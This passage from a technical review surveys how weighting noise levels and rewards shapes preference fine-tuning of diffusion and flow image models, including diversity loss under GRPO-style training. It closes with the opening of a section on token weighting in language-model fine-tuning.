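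In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024), Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart added noise to a photograph, had a diffusion model remove it, and compared the result with the original. As they raised the noise level, the match in low-level features declined smoothly, but the chance of getting back an object of the same class dropped abruptly at a certain level. Beyond that level, the new picture could show a different kind of object and still contain small elements of the old one.

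Frequency analysis gives similar results. *From Competition to Synergy* (Huang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) splits the images from successive generation steps into low spatial frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, and high ones, which carry edges and texture. The low-frequency energy settled early, while *s* was still high. The high-frequency energy built up steadily over the whole process, so detail does not form only in the last steps.

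Researchers can test what an image generator can recognise at each noise level by using it as a classifier. They add noise to an image, have the network estimate that noise once for each candidate caption, and pick the caption that gives the smallest error. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion this way on 33 tasks involving objects, attributes, positions and counts.

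The useful noise levels differed between tasks and between models. Stable Diffusion 2.0 got some answers right at every noise level when it classified pictures made by the newer Stable Diffusion 3 medium. In the reverse test, Stable Diffusion 3 medium scored zero at more than half of the levels, mainly those with little noise. Some earlier diffusion classifiers weighted errors by exp(−7*s*) for every model, so an error at *s* = 0.1 counted about 270 times as much as the same error at *s* = 0.9. For Stable Diffusion 3 medium, that would put most of the weight on low noise levels, where the model was least able to tell these captions apart.

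Jeong and colleagues illustrate the reason with a picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear. They added noise to it and had Stable Diffusion 3 medium regenerate it with either the right caption or a wrong one. Starting from *s* = 0.1, the caption made almost no difference. Starting from *s* = 0.96, the caption had a strong effect, but the original structure was lost. Only starting points between about 0.73 and 0.93 let the caption change the content while keeping that structure.

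Jeong and colleagues then learned a separate weighting for each task from 5% of its data and used another 5% for validation. The accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3 medium rose from 63% to 98% on a test of matching attributes to objects, and from 30% to 42% on a test of spatial relations. The two older models gained little. The noise levels that matter for a feature therefore differ between generators. Jeong and colleagues suspect that the newer model uses some levels poorly because its training data were smaller, more heavily filtered and closer to human taste. If so, training towards human preferences weakened the model at particular noise levels, but they did not compare models trained with and without such data.

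### A weak preference signal at high noise

In the Diffusion-DPO loss, the implicit reward $\rho_s(y)$ measures how much better the model estimates noise than the reference model does. Kang and colleagues divided the noise levels into ten bands, drew 500 image pairs for each, and found that the implicit reward was far smaller at high noise. When an image is almost pure noise, estimating the noise is easy, so both models make small errors that differ little. Diffusion-DPO's training signal is therefore weakest at the noise levels where layout forms.

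Kang and colleagues responded in two ways. They sampled high noise more often, with probabilities that fall geometrically towards the clean image, and they replaced the constant step weight with

$$\lambda(s) = 1 + a\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

The fraction is the inverse square root of the signal-to-noise ratio, which is $(1-s)^2/s^2$. The function norm rescales the fraction across the noise levels, and $a$, set to 1 or 2, controls the size of the increase. Stable Diffusion 1.5 mixes image and noise in somewhat different proportions from the straight-line mixture, so *s* here means the straight-line level with the same signal-to-noise ratio. Before rescaling, the fraction is 0.11 at *s* = 0.1, 1 at *s* = 0.5 and 9 at *s* = 0.9, so nearly all the extra weight goes to the noisiest images. The weight never falls below 1, because too small a value would weaken the tie to the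 reference model and could ruin the pictures.

They also periodically replaced the frozen reference model with the current model, until the reference had moved a set distance from the original. Together, the changes raised the average win rate against Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts from 69.4% to 78.8%. The average covers five automatic judges. Their ablation separates most of the contributions:

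| Reference model | Sampling of noise levels | Step weight | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Even | Constant | 69.4% |
| Frozen | Mostly high noise | Constant | 67.8% |
| Updated | Even | Constant | 76.8% |
| Updated | Mostly high noise | Constant | 77.0% |
| Updated | Mostly high noise | Higher at high noise | 78.8% |

The updated reference model accounts for about 7.5 of the 9.4 points. Reweighting adds another two points, almost all from $\lambda(s)$. Kang and colleagues did not test $\lambda(s)$ with a frozen reference model, so its effect on ordinary Diffusion-DPO is unknown.

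Sampling high noise levels more often with a frozen reference model made the average worse. The win rate fell by three points under PickScore but rose by six under the aesthetic judge. The aesthetic judge presumably responds not only to fine texture but also to composition and lighting, which take shape at high noise.

With the updated reference model, oversampling made the model diverge sharply from the original at high noise. Adding $\lambda(s)$, the other form of reweighting, reduced that divergence, even though the win rate went up. The divergence probably fell because $\lambda(s)$ also multiplies $\beta$, which holds the model closer to the reference.

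### Sigmoid weights, masks and step-by-step comparisons

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, also shifted weight towards high noise. Their method, CaPO, needs no human annotators. It generates 16 images per prompt, and reward models estimate how often each image would beat the others. Training then fits the difference in implicit reward between two images to the difference in these estimated win rates. The step weight on the noise-prediction loss is a sigmoid of the signal-to-noise ratio, which in terms of *s* becomes

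$$w(s) = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^{-b}(1-s)^2}$$

The constant $b$ sets where the weight drops off. At $b = 1.5$, their best setting for the generator SDXL, the weight is 0.05 at *s* = 0.1, 0.82 at *s* = 0.5 and almost 1 at *s* = 0.9. Lee and colleagues compared it with a constant weight, using win rates over the original SDXL:

| Step weight | Overall preference | Match to prompt | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
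| Constant | 56.5% | 51.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid, *b* = 1.0 | 59.1% | 54.5% | 73.3% |
| Sigmoid, *b* = 1.5 | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% |
| Sigmoid, *b* = 2.0 | 58.6% | 52.6% | 75.2% |

This tests weighting more directly than Kang and colleagues' main result, because the reference model and the rest of the method stay the same. Aesthetics again improved the most when low noise levels got less weight. A smaller $b$, which puts even less weight on the cleaner images, did worse than 1.5 on every score. However, the sigmoid, like $\lambda(s)$, also changes the restraint at each noise level.

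For Stable Diffusion 3 medium, Lee and colleagues chose $b = -1$ and applied the weights to velocity errors instead. With training draws spread evenly over the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, the weight on those errors peaks near *s* = 0.62 and falls on both sides.

Step-by-step preference optimization, by Liang and colleagues, aims to improve fine detail. Diffusion-DPO applies one label to all noise levels, even if an annotator chose a picture purely for its layout. The step-by-step method instead generates several candidates from the same partly denoised image at each step. A preference model that can rate noisy images selects a better and a worse candidate for training, and generation continues from a candidate picked at random. The candidates inherit the same layout, so they differ mostly in small visual details. Liang and colleagues report that training on these differences clearly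 improves aesthetics, and that the images match the prompt at least as well as the original model's.

SIPO (stabilized and improved preference optimization) instead masks steps that carry little information, giving them a step weight of zero. It also uses importance weights to correct for the gap between the training images and what the current model would generate, and it clips extreme values. The aim is mainly stability, because a few low-information steps can add a lot of noise to the update.

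These choices conflict less than they seem to, because Liang and colleagues changed what the training pairs compare, while Lee and colleagues kept whole-image comparisons and changed how much each noise level counts. The methods also differ in data, models and judges, so we can't tell from their published gains which noise levels matter most for human preferences.

### Six rewards on one image generator

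A controlled experiment has to hold the model and method fixed and vary only the weights and the reward. Ma and colleagues did this in September 2026 with a small flow-matching model that generates CIFAR-10 images without prompts. They trained it with reinforcement learning, using group-based advantages as in GRPO but no KL penalty. The weight on the velocity loss came from a family with one parameter,

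$$w(s) \propto s^{\,p}$$

Their own notation runs from noise to data and uses a parameter $\alpha$, with $p = 2(1-\alpha)$. They applied the weights by sampling, so a larger $p$ means more training draws at high noise:

| *p* | Equivalent training target | Share of draws above *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Velocity | 20% |
| 2 | Clean image | 49% |
| 4 | None of the usual ones | 67% |
| 8 | None of the usual ones | 87% |

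The six rewards range from object identity to edge statistics. The best values below come from comparing seven weightings at several loss scales. Of these weightings, $p = 4$ emphasized high noise the most.

| Reward | What earns a high score | Best *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-A35 | A car, with red in a set part of the image | 4 |
| Mixed | A car, with fine red texture in that part | 4, or 3 at larger scales |
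| CLIP | A car, as judged by a network trained on images and captions | 4 |
| SimCLR | A car, as judged by a network trained on images alone | 4 |
| Edge | Edge statistics like those of real CIFAR-10 images | 2 |
| Digit7 | A handwritten seven with a suitable layout | 2 or 3 |

The differences were large for some rewards. In a wider comparison, the average peak score for CLIP, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.865 with $p = 8$ and 0.387 with $p = 2$. For Digit7, it was 0.654 with $p = 2$ and 0.311 with the plain velocity loss.

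Ma and colleagues derive what a reward can teach at each noise level. Take the distribution of images that the reward favours and the model's current distribution, and add the same amount of noise to both. For a weak reward, the log-ratio of the two at a noisy image $z$ is approximately

$$\Delta_s(z) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(y) \mid z_s = z\,\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(y)\,\right]\Big)$$

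This is the expected reward of the finished image, given the noisy one, minus the average reward. How it varies across noisy images determines the correction to the velocity. Suppose 10% of a model's images show cars, and the reward is 1 for a car and 0 otherwise. If some noisy images at *s* = 0.8 become cars 40% of the time, their expected reward is 0.3 above average, and the model can learn to steer towards them. With a reward for sharp edges, every noisy image at that level might lead to roughly the same score, leaving the model almost nothing to learn there.

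Edge fits this account because it did best with a weaker emphasis on high noise than the car rewards did. Mixed also fits, even though it rewards fine texture and did best with heavy weight on high noise. Its score is a car score multiplied by a texture score, so texture adds little until the model makes cars. A reward's most obvious feature therefore doesn't always indicate which noise levels it needs.

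Digit7 is harder to explain by coarse and fine features. A handwritten seven is defined by its overall shape, yet a moderate weighting worked better than an extreme one. Ma and colleagues point out that the generator already makes cars, whereas CIFAR-10 contains no handwritten digits. They propose that the best weighting depends on the gap between the model's current images and the images that receive a high reward. Changes at a few noise levels may be enough if the model only has to do something more often, but new behaviour may require coordinated changes at many levels.

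They looked for this coordination in the gradients. At each checkpoint they generated four independent batches of images, computed the gradient in 12 noise bands for each batch, and measured the cosine between gradients from different bands in different batches. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Comparing bands within a single batch would have overstated the agreement, because the same images and advantages affect all of them.

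In successful runs with car rewards, only some bands agreed. For Digit7 after 100 updates, the average cosine between different bands was 0.14 to 0.18 in the runs with $p$ of 2, 4 and 6, but 0.08 in the lower-scoring run with $p = 0$. Simulated robots that learned to move from scratch often began with broad agreement, which later weakened. These patterns fit the hypothesis, but agreement does not guarantee progress. With $p = 2$, two of the car rewards got worse late in training while agreement between the bands grew.

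If the gap matters, the best weighting should change as the model closes it. Ma and colleagues tested this by starting with high noise and gradually moving weight towards lower noise:

| Reward | Change in *p* | Peak score | Best fixed weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8 to 2 | 0.911 | 0.865 |
| Mixed | 8 to 3 | 0.987 | 0.908 |
| Digit7 | 6 to 0 | 0.690 | 0.654 |

In the most telling case, Digit7, velocity weighting did badly when Ma and colleagues used it from the start but helped after a phase of high-noise training. For robots, they found gains with the opposite schedule, which moved weight towards high noise during training. The evidence for the hypothesis is still indirect. They did not measure the gap, only one of the six image rewards lay outside the model's pretraining categories, and they designed the schedules after seeing earlier learning curves. Each image result averages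 three runs.

They also tested larger text-to-image models, with a single run per setting. Values of $p$ between 0 and 1 worked best for a legible-lettering reward, while $p = 2$ worked best for GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colours and positions. With PickScore as the reward, $p = 0$ led after 200 updates, but $p = 3$ and $p = 4$ were ahead after 300.

### Effects on abilities the model already had

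Kang et al. and Ma et al. reported only reward scores. Ma et al. found that training deteriorated less under several rewards when they replaced velocity weighting with clean-image weighting. Because they measured this with the rewards, the result does not show whether a model that learned to make cars could still draw, for example, ships and horses.

Lee and colleagues did test other abilities. CaPO raised SDXL's overall GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.59. Counting improved from 0.39 to 0.48, and the score for positions stayed at 0.15. On Stable Diffusion 3 medium, the overall score rose from 0.68 to 0.71, though positions fell from 0.32 to 0.31. But they ran GenEval only on the finished models and the originals, not on a model trained with constant weights, so the lack of forgetting could be due to the rewards, one of which measured the match to the prompt, rather than the weighting.

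Another of their experiments suggests that the reward mattered a good deal. They trained SDXL on aesthetics alone, using the same sigmoid weights with different loss functions. The DPO version won 81.8% of comparisons with the original model on aesthetics but only 46.4% on matching the prompt. With CaPO's loss, the figures were 83.1% and 49.6%. Moving weight towards high noise did not by itself keep images matching the prompt when the reward didn't measure that.

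Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that weighting can protect an old ability. They trained UNO, a model that takes a subject from a reference picture and draws it in a new scene, such as someone's cat in a police outfit. They used GRPO with two rewards, one for preserving the subject's identity and one for following the prompt. Their schedule gave the prompt reward 70% of the weight at high noise and 30% at low noise, with the rest going to identity. They also added a synergy term, which adjusts an image's advantage according to whether the two rewards agree.

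| Training | Identity | Match to prompt | Human preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original UNO) | 0.760 | 0.304 | 7.87 |
| Equal weights, no synergy term | 0.861 | 0.235 | 4.12 |
| Equal weights, synergy term | 0.811 | 0.278 | 7.23 |
| Schedule, no synergy term | 0.795 | 0.295 | 7.95 |
| Schedule, synergy term | 0.812 | 0.301 | 8.32 |

Training used the human preference score as the prompt reward. A CLIP model measured the match to the prompt, which was not a training reward. With the synergy term, equal weights and the schedule preserved identity equally well, but the match to the prompt fell by 0.026 under equal weights and by only 0.003 under the schedule. Because the models had learned the identity task to the same degree, less training can't easily explain the smaller drop. Huang and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs.

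They also reversed the schedule, so that identity counted most at high noise. With the synergy term, identity fell to 0.613 and the human preference score to 5.58, both well below the original model's scores. The two schedules used the same range of weights, so the order of the weights mattered.

Sharpening the division did not help either. When Huang and colleagues gave the prompt reward all the weight at high noise and none at low noise, the match to the prompt dropped to 0.272 and the human preference score to 6.39. They attribute this to the model overfitting the reference picture in the last steps and ignoring the text. The choice of reward at low noise can therefore harm even an ability that depends mainly on high noise.

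## Why do preference-tuned image models make similar pictures, and can reweighting stop it?

Preference-tuned image models make similar pictures mainly because their training objective favours a few high-scoring pictures. Step weights influence how fast variety disappears and whether the pictures lose it in their layouts or their details. Some weightings have kept more variety at a similar or higher reward, but large text-to-image models trained with them still lost much of their variety. Rewarding variety directly has worked better than reweighting.

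### An optimum narrower than the pretrained model

Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies the pretrained probability of a picture with reward $r$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as the earlier exact solution shows. If the pretrained model makes two pictures equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward picture becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.01$.

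The effect on a whole collection is just as strong. Suppose a model makes ten equally common kinds of picture that have nothing in common, so their Vendi score is 10 before training. If their rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the score at the optimum is 9.6 for $\beta = 1$, 2.8 for $\beta = 0.1$ and barely above 1 for $\beta = 0.01$.

The KL penalty is small even when a model stops making whole kinds of picture. A model that makes only one of ten equally common kinds has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from the pretrained model. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty subtracts 0.023 from the reward, so making only the best kind increases the penalized reward if that kind's reward is more than 0.023 above the average for all ten.

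The formula contains no step weights. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives it for any reference distribution, whether or not a model builds its outputs in steps. Reweighting the steps therefore can't remove the narrowing unless it changes the balance between reward and penalty.

Many developers leave the penalty out because it slows learning. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe what happens then with an equation from evolutionary biology. If $w_k$ is the share of pictures of kind *k* and $\bar r_k$ is their average reward, then

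$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j\,\bar r_j\Big)$$

Kinds of picture that score above the current average grow more common and the others shrink, until only the highest-scoring kind remains. The solution is $w_k(t) \propto w_k(0)\exp(\bar r_k t)$, which is the formula for the optimum with $\beta = 1/t$. In this simplified model, stopping early has the same effect as a stronger penalty, and every further round of training narrows the output.

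### How much variety models lose

The narrowing is large. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GRPO, using PickScore as the reward. The model's Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from 79.0 to 36.9. With a KL penalty it fell only to 43.7, but the reward also rose less.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, found a similar trade-off in FLUX.1-dev, a large flow-matching model. They trained it with *Flow-GRPO* (2025), the method that brought GRPO to such models, and then made 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts. They computed Vendi scores with DINO, an image-recognition network:

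| Training | PickScore | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 3.64 |

The penalty prevented about a third of the loss in variety but also removed about three fifths of the gain in PickScore. Much of its benefit could therefore have come from the model learning less.

Developers of language models often counter a loss of variety by rewarding entropy at each token. Tan and colleagues explain why the equivalent does little for image generators. At each step, Flow-GRPO draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution. The network sets the centre of that distribution, but the noise schedule fixes its width. The entropy depends only on the width, so it stays the same even while the centres for different starting noises move towards similar pictures. Giving some steps a larger entropy bonus than others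 can't help, because each step's entropy is fixed. In their test, an ordinary entropy bonus left the Vendi score at 2.74.

### Variety is settled early

Two experiments trace the loss of diversity to the high-noise steps, where the evidence in the previous section indicates that layout also forms. Liu, Huang and colleagues generated sets of pictures that shared their first few denoising steps and were then denoised separately. They compared the pictures using DreamSim, a measure of visual difference trained to match human judgements. The more steps the pictures shared, the more alike they were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in diversity, so an early step affected diversity roughly four times as much, on average, as a later one.

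That test shows when pictures come to differ, but not at which steps fine-tuning changes them. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) examined this in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, using a 40-step generator of celebrity faces. They had fine-tuned it with DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method that scores the finished picture and updates every step. They started each picture with the fine-tuned model and switched to the pretrained one partway through. Most of the changes due to fine-tuning were in place after the noisiest steps, and switching halfway made little difference to the final picture. They tested only 15 generation paths for each model, though the pattern was the same for all three rewards.

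### The usual penalty is weakest at high noise

The KL penalty in the objective compares distributions of finished pictures, which are hard to compute. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) explains that developers replace it with a penalty at each step. The way Flow-GRPO adds noise determines the weight of each step.

Let $\Delta v$ be the difference between the velocities predicted by the current and the reference model. During generation, Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise with variance $\sigma_s^2\,\Delta s$, where $\Delta s$ is the size of the step and

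$$\sigma_s = a\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

The constant $a$ sets the overall amount of randomness. Under the update rule that Liu, Huang and colleagues give, a velocity difference shifts the centre of the next image by $(1 + a^2/2)\,\Delta s\,\Delta v$. This shift has the same size at every noise level. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, so

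$$\mathrm{KL}_s = \frac{(1+a^2/2)^2\,\Delta s^2\,\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2}{2\,\sigma_s^2\,\Delta s} = \frac{\Delta s}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{a}{2}\right)^{2}\frac{1-s}{s}\,\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2$$

The penalty on velocity drift therefore scales as $(1-s)/s$. This factor is 9 at *s* = 0.1, 1 at *s* = 0.5 and 0.11 at *s* = 0.9, so the penalty for the same drift is 81 times smaller at *s* = 0.9 than at *s* = 0.1. Liu, Huang and colleagues see this as a mismatch, because the penalty is weakest where the model determines the layout and strongest where it only refines details.

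These weights make sense, however, because KL divergence measures how detectable a shift is, and heavy noise makes a shift harder to detect. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correctly weighted sum over all steps is the KL divergence between whole generation paths, which is an upper limit on the divergence between the finished pictures. Other weights generally don't provide that guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't protect variety very well, since dropping nine kinds of picture out of ten adds only 2.3 to the divergence. Penalizing early drift more heavily means deciding that layouts matter more than KL divergence implies.

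### DiverseGRPO's penalty on early steps

Liu, Huang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with half the squared distance between the two centres, without dividing by the variance. They applied it only to the first four steps. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten steps and FLUX.1-dev with six, so the penalty covered 40% of the steps in the first model and two thirds in the second.

Because the shift doesn't depend on the noise level, the new penalty weights velocity drift equally at each of those steps, provided the steps are the same size, and gives later drift no weight. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe it as a stronger early constraint. It is stronger in absolute terms only if its coefficient is large enough, but it moves the balance towards high noise either way.

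The table compares the full method, DiverseGRPO, with Flow-GRPO. Diversity is the average DreamSim distance. FID measures how far the pictures have moved from the pretrained model's, so a lower FID is better. HPSv3 is another model of human preferences.

| Model and reward | Diversity, Flow-GRPO | Diversity, DiverseGRPO | FID, Flow-GRPO | FID, DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 56.2 | 43.1 |
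| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 34.0 | 29.8 |

Diversity was 14% to 19% higher, and the quality scores were slightly higher too. The models had not simply learned less.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the step weights, because the Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty and DiverseGRPO also includes a separate reward for variety. The baseline omitted the penalty because it slowed improvement too much. For each prompt, DiverseGRPO clusters the pictures by visual similarity and gives each picture a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of pictures and $n$ is the size of the picture's cluster. In a group of 16, a picture from a cluster of 12 gets a bonus of 1.15, and one from a cluster of four gets 2.

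In an ablation, the early penalty raised diversity on its own, and adding the cluster bonus raised it considerably further. Extending the penalty to more steps brought limited extra gains. These results support penalizing early drift over using no penalty, but they don't show that an early penalty protects more variety than one that is spread over all the steps and lowers reward by the same amount.

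### Leaving the noisiest steps untrained

A developer can also protect early steps by giving the reward no weight there. Barceló and colleagues did this in 2024 with Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF). HRF starts from an existing picture instead of pure noise, adds noise up to a chosen step, and has the model finish the picture several times. It then applies DDPO only to the steps from that point on.

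In the basic setting, the starting points came from three windows, around steps 10, 20 and 30 of 40, so the first eight or so steps received no training and the last ten received training from every starting point. A second variant, HRF-D, chooses the starting step automatically to get a large gain in reward with little change to the original picture.

If the early steps really stayed fixed, the optimum would change. Let $z$ be the partly denoised picture at the point where training begins. The model would keep producing each $z$ as often as before, and the reward could only reshape what follows:

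$$\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid z)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z(z)}\right]$$

Here $Z(z)$ makes the probabilities sum to one for each starting point. If $z$ already fixed the layout, two equally common layouts would stay equally common even if one scored higher. The model would therefore gain no reward from producing the better layout more often. In practice, all the steps share parameters, so training the later ones also changes the early ones somewhat.

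Barceló and colleagues tested three rewards: an aesthetic score from 1 to 10, large JPEG file size (incompressibility), and small JPEG file size (compressibility). They computed Vendi scores from CLIP features of 2,142 pictures.

| Reward | Measure | Before training | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Score | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| | Vendi score | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
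| Incompressibility | File size | 17.26 | 21.59 | 23.81 | 38.77 |
| | Vendi score | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |
| Compressibility | File size | 17.26 | 5.30 | 8.40 | 5.20 |
| | Vendi score | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |

On aesthetics, HRF kept almost all of the variety, but it achieved only 16% of DDPO's gain in reward. If variety fell in proportion to the gain in reward, a model with 16% of DDPO's gain would have a Vendi score of about 9.4, not far below HRF's 9.89. HRF may therefore have kept its variety mostly because it learned less.

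HRF-D's result is harder to dismiss in this way. It achieved 68% of DDPO's gain in reward, which would put its Vendi score at about 6.4 under the same assumption, but it scored 9.59. Variety might vanish mainly late in training, but that would explain the result only if the loss grew faster than the fifth power of the gain in reward. However, HRF-D used a learning rate 30 times as high as DDPO's on this task, so the steps were not the only difference between the two runs.

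Incompressibility is the better test because all three methods used the same learning rate. Both variants kept more variety than DDPO even though they gained more reward, so learning less can't explain the difference.

Compressibility had the opposite effect from the other rewards, raising diversity under all three methods. The formula for the optimum allows this. Suppose 90% of a model's pictures are of one kind and 10% of another, and the rarer kind scores 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the split becomes about 55 to 45. A reward narrows the output when it favours what is already common, but can broaden it when it favours something rare. Pictures that compress well may be rare for a model that generates similar, detailed faces. Barceló and colleagues saw the pictures become darker, and they don't count the extra diversity as a success because they wanted to preserve the pretrained model's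 variety, not replace it.

### Rewarding variety directly

Several methods from 2026 preserve variety without reweighting training steps. DRIFT, from Liu, Li and colleagues, changes training in three ways. It generates twice as many candidates as it needs and keeps a half whose rewards are close together, which removes pictures with extreme rewards. It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt during training, with more noise in the early steps. It also gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group.

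Liu, Li and colleagues also tested DiverseGRPO, on different prompts from the ones in its original evaluation. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they found:

| Training | Reward | Vendi score | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 72.7 | 0.647 |
| GRPO | 0.735 | 36.2 | 0.376 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.741 | 39.1 | 0.401 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.859 | 42.6 | 0.440 |
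| DRIFT | 0.913 | 44.0 | 0.469 |

DiverseGRPO did better than GRPO with a KL penalty on all three measures, and DRIFT did better still, but DiverseGRPO and DRIFT each lost around 40% of the pretrained model's Vendi score. Their advantage also varied with the reward. When Liu, Li and colleagues trained the same model on HPSv2, an earlier version of HPSv3, DiverseGRPO had higher DreamSim diversity than plain GRPO but a lower Vendi score (31.5 compared with 33.8).

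Liu, Li and colleagues present a proof that DRIFT's bonus leaves the best possible policy unchanged. The proof builds on a theorem that normally requires the bonus to cancel out over a whole generation. DRIFT's bonus doesn't fully cancel. It leaves the diversity of the finished picture, which depends on what the model makes. The bonus therefore seems to change the best possible policy, and if it didn't, it could only delay the collapse.

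Comparing methods at different rewards can be misleading, so Passaro and colleagues measured each model's diversity when it first scored 0.95 on GenEval, which tests objects, counts, colours and positions. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose DreamSim diversity was 0.302 before training and 0.155 after Flow-GRPO. With a faster method called RAM, tripling the KL coefficient raised diversity from 0.163 to 0.184, but raising the coefficient further stopped the model from reaching 0.95.

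They then kept the coefficient at an intermediate value, where diversity had been 0.170, and added a reward for pictures that differed from others generated from the same prompt. This raised diversity to 0.218. Another version rewarded distance from the model's other current pictures and penalized distance from the pretrained model's pictures. It reached a diversity of 0.200 and stayed closer to the pretrained model. Passaro and colleagues argue that the usual penalty controls the finished pictures only indirectly, because it also penalizes changes during generation that don't affect the final distribution. All these figures are averages over three runs, except the one for Flow-GRPO.

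Tan and colleagues rewarded variety differently, by measuring the spread at each step in the features of an image-recognition network, where two faces with different expressions are further apart than two with slightly different pixels. With features from PickScore's own network and a strong bonus for variety, FLUX.1-dev reached a PickScore of 0.235 and a DINO-based Vendi score of 6.41, compared with 0.233 and 3.64 with the KL penalty. The Vendi score was higher than the pretrained model's 5.14, but the gain in PickScore was just over half of plain Flow-GRPO's.

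That result is difficult to match by reweighting a KL penalty, because the penalty can only hold a model near its starting point. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) left the KL penalty out of its main experiments. It calls the best way to retain variation with a KL penalty "an open problem" and suggests a reward component that targets diversity.

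### Higher preference scores from the steps that decide variety

The image methods of Kang, Lee and their colleagues, described in the previous section, improved preference scores by putting more weight on the high-noise steps, where pictures from the same prompt diverge. The same reweighting could therefore also speed up the loss of variety.

Few studies have measured both step weighting and image diversity. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys a field of more than 200 papers and treats the two subjects separately. For methods that reweight or select steps, it mainly discusses preference scores and training speed. One of these methods, PCPO, weights each step by its contribution to the reward. A separate section lists five methods that preserve diversity, of which only DiverseGRPO changes the balance between steps.

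In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) measured reward and diversity under different choices of steps. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generated pictures in 20 steps, to match its prompts more closely. They compared models by Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises clear objects in individual pictures and many kinds of object across the set.

Updating any five of the 20 steps gave a higher Inception Score than updating all 20, at comparable reward. In a version that also branched into several pictures partway through, updating any five steps worked better than updating only late ones. Neupane and colleagues conclude, contrary to Barceló and colleagues, that developers should train early steps too.

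Both groups reason from the fact that an early change alters the finished picture more than a late one. Barceló and colleagues take this as a reason to leave early steps alone, while Neupane and colleagues include them so that the model can reach high-scoring pictures with fewer changes. Neupane and colleagues also found that training few steps narrows the model's range of outputs less. They estimated the logarithm of the volume of pictures that the generator produces from a given volume of starting noise, and it was 1,605 higher (standard error 437) when they trained few steps.

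These results suggest that HRF may instead preserve variety because it trains fewer steps than DDPO, regardless of which steps it trains. Barceló and colleagues did not compare HRF with a run that trained equally few steps spread over all noise levels.

The *iADD* experiment also has weaknesses. Inception Score mixes quality with variety and can miss differences in layout between pictures of the same object. The scores ranged only from 1.35 for the pretrained model to about 1.28 for some of the trained ones. If training drew five new steps at random in each round, as the description suggests, every step had the same average weight as in full training. The benefit would then come from sparser updates, not from a better weighting.

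It is unclear whether emphasizing high noise in Diffusion-DPO increases or reduces variety. The step weight that Kang and colleagues used with it raised preference scores but also held the model closer to the reference model at high noise. This might have protected variety, but they did not measure whether it did.

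## Which tokens do most damage to a language model's general abilities?

In supervised fine-tuning, the most damaging tokens appear to be those that contradict the model's confident predictions. Giving these tokens less weight has often reduced forgetting, although tests of some methods have given conflicting results. There is less evidence for preference fine-tuning, and it comes mainly from one set of DPO experiments, in which training on a selected half of the tokens improved preference scores and reduced forgetting.

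### Position, confidence and gradients

The simplest weights depend on a token's position in the answer. DPO with temporal decay multiplies the log-ratio of the token at position *k* by $\gamma^{k-1}$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the hundredth token has 0.14 times the weight of the first, and the first hundred tokens have at least 87% of the total weight, however long the answer is. This weighting protects old abilities only if the damaging tokens tend to come late, because an early token keeps almost its full weight even if it contradicts what the model has already learned.

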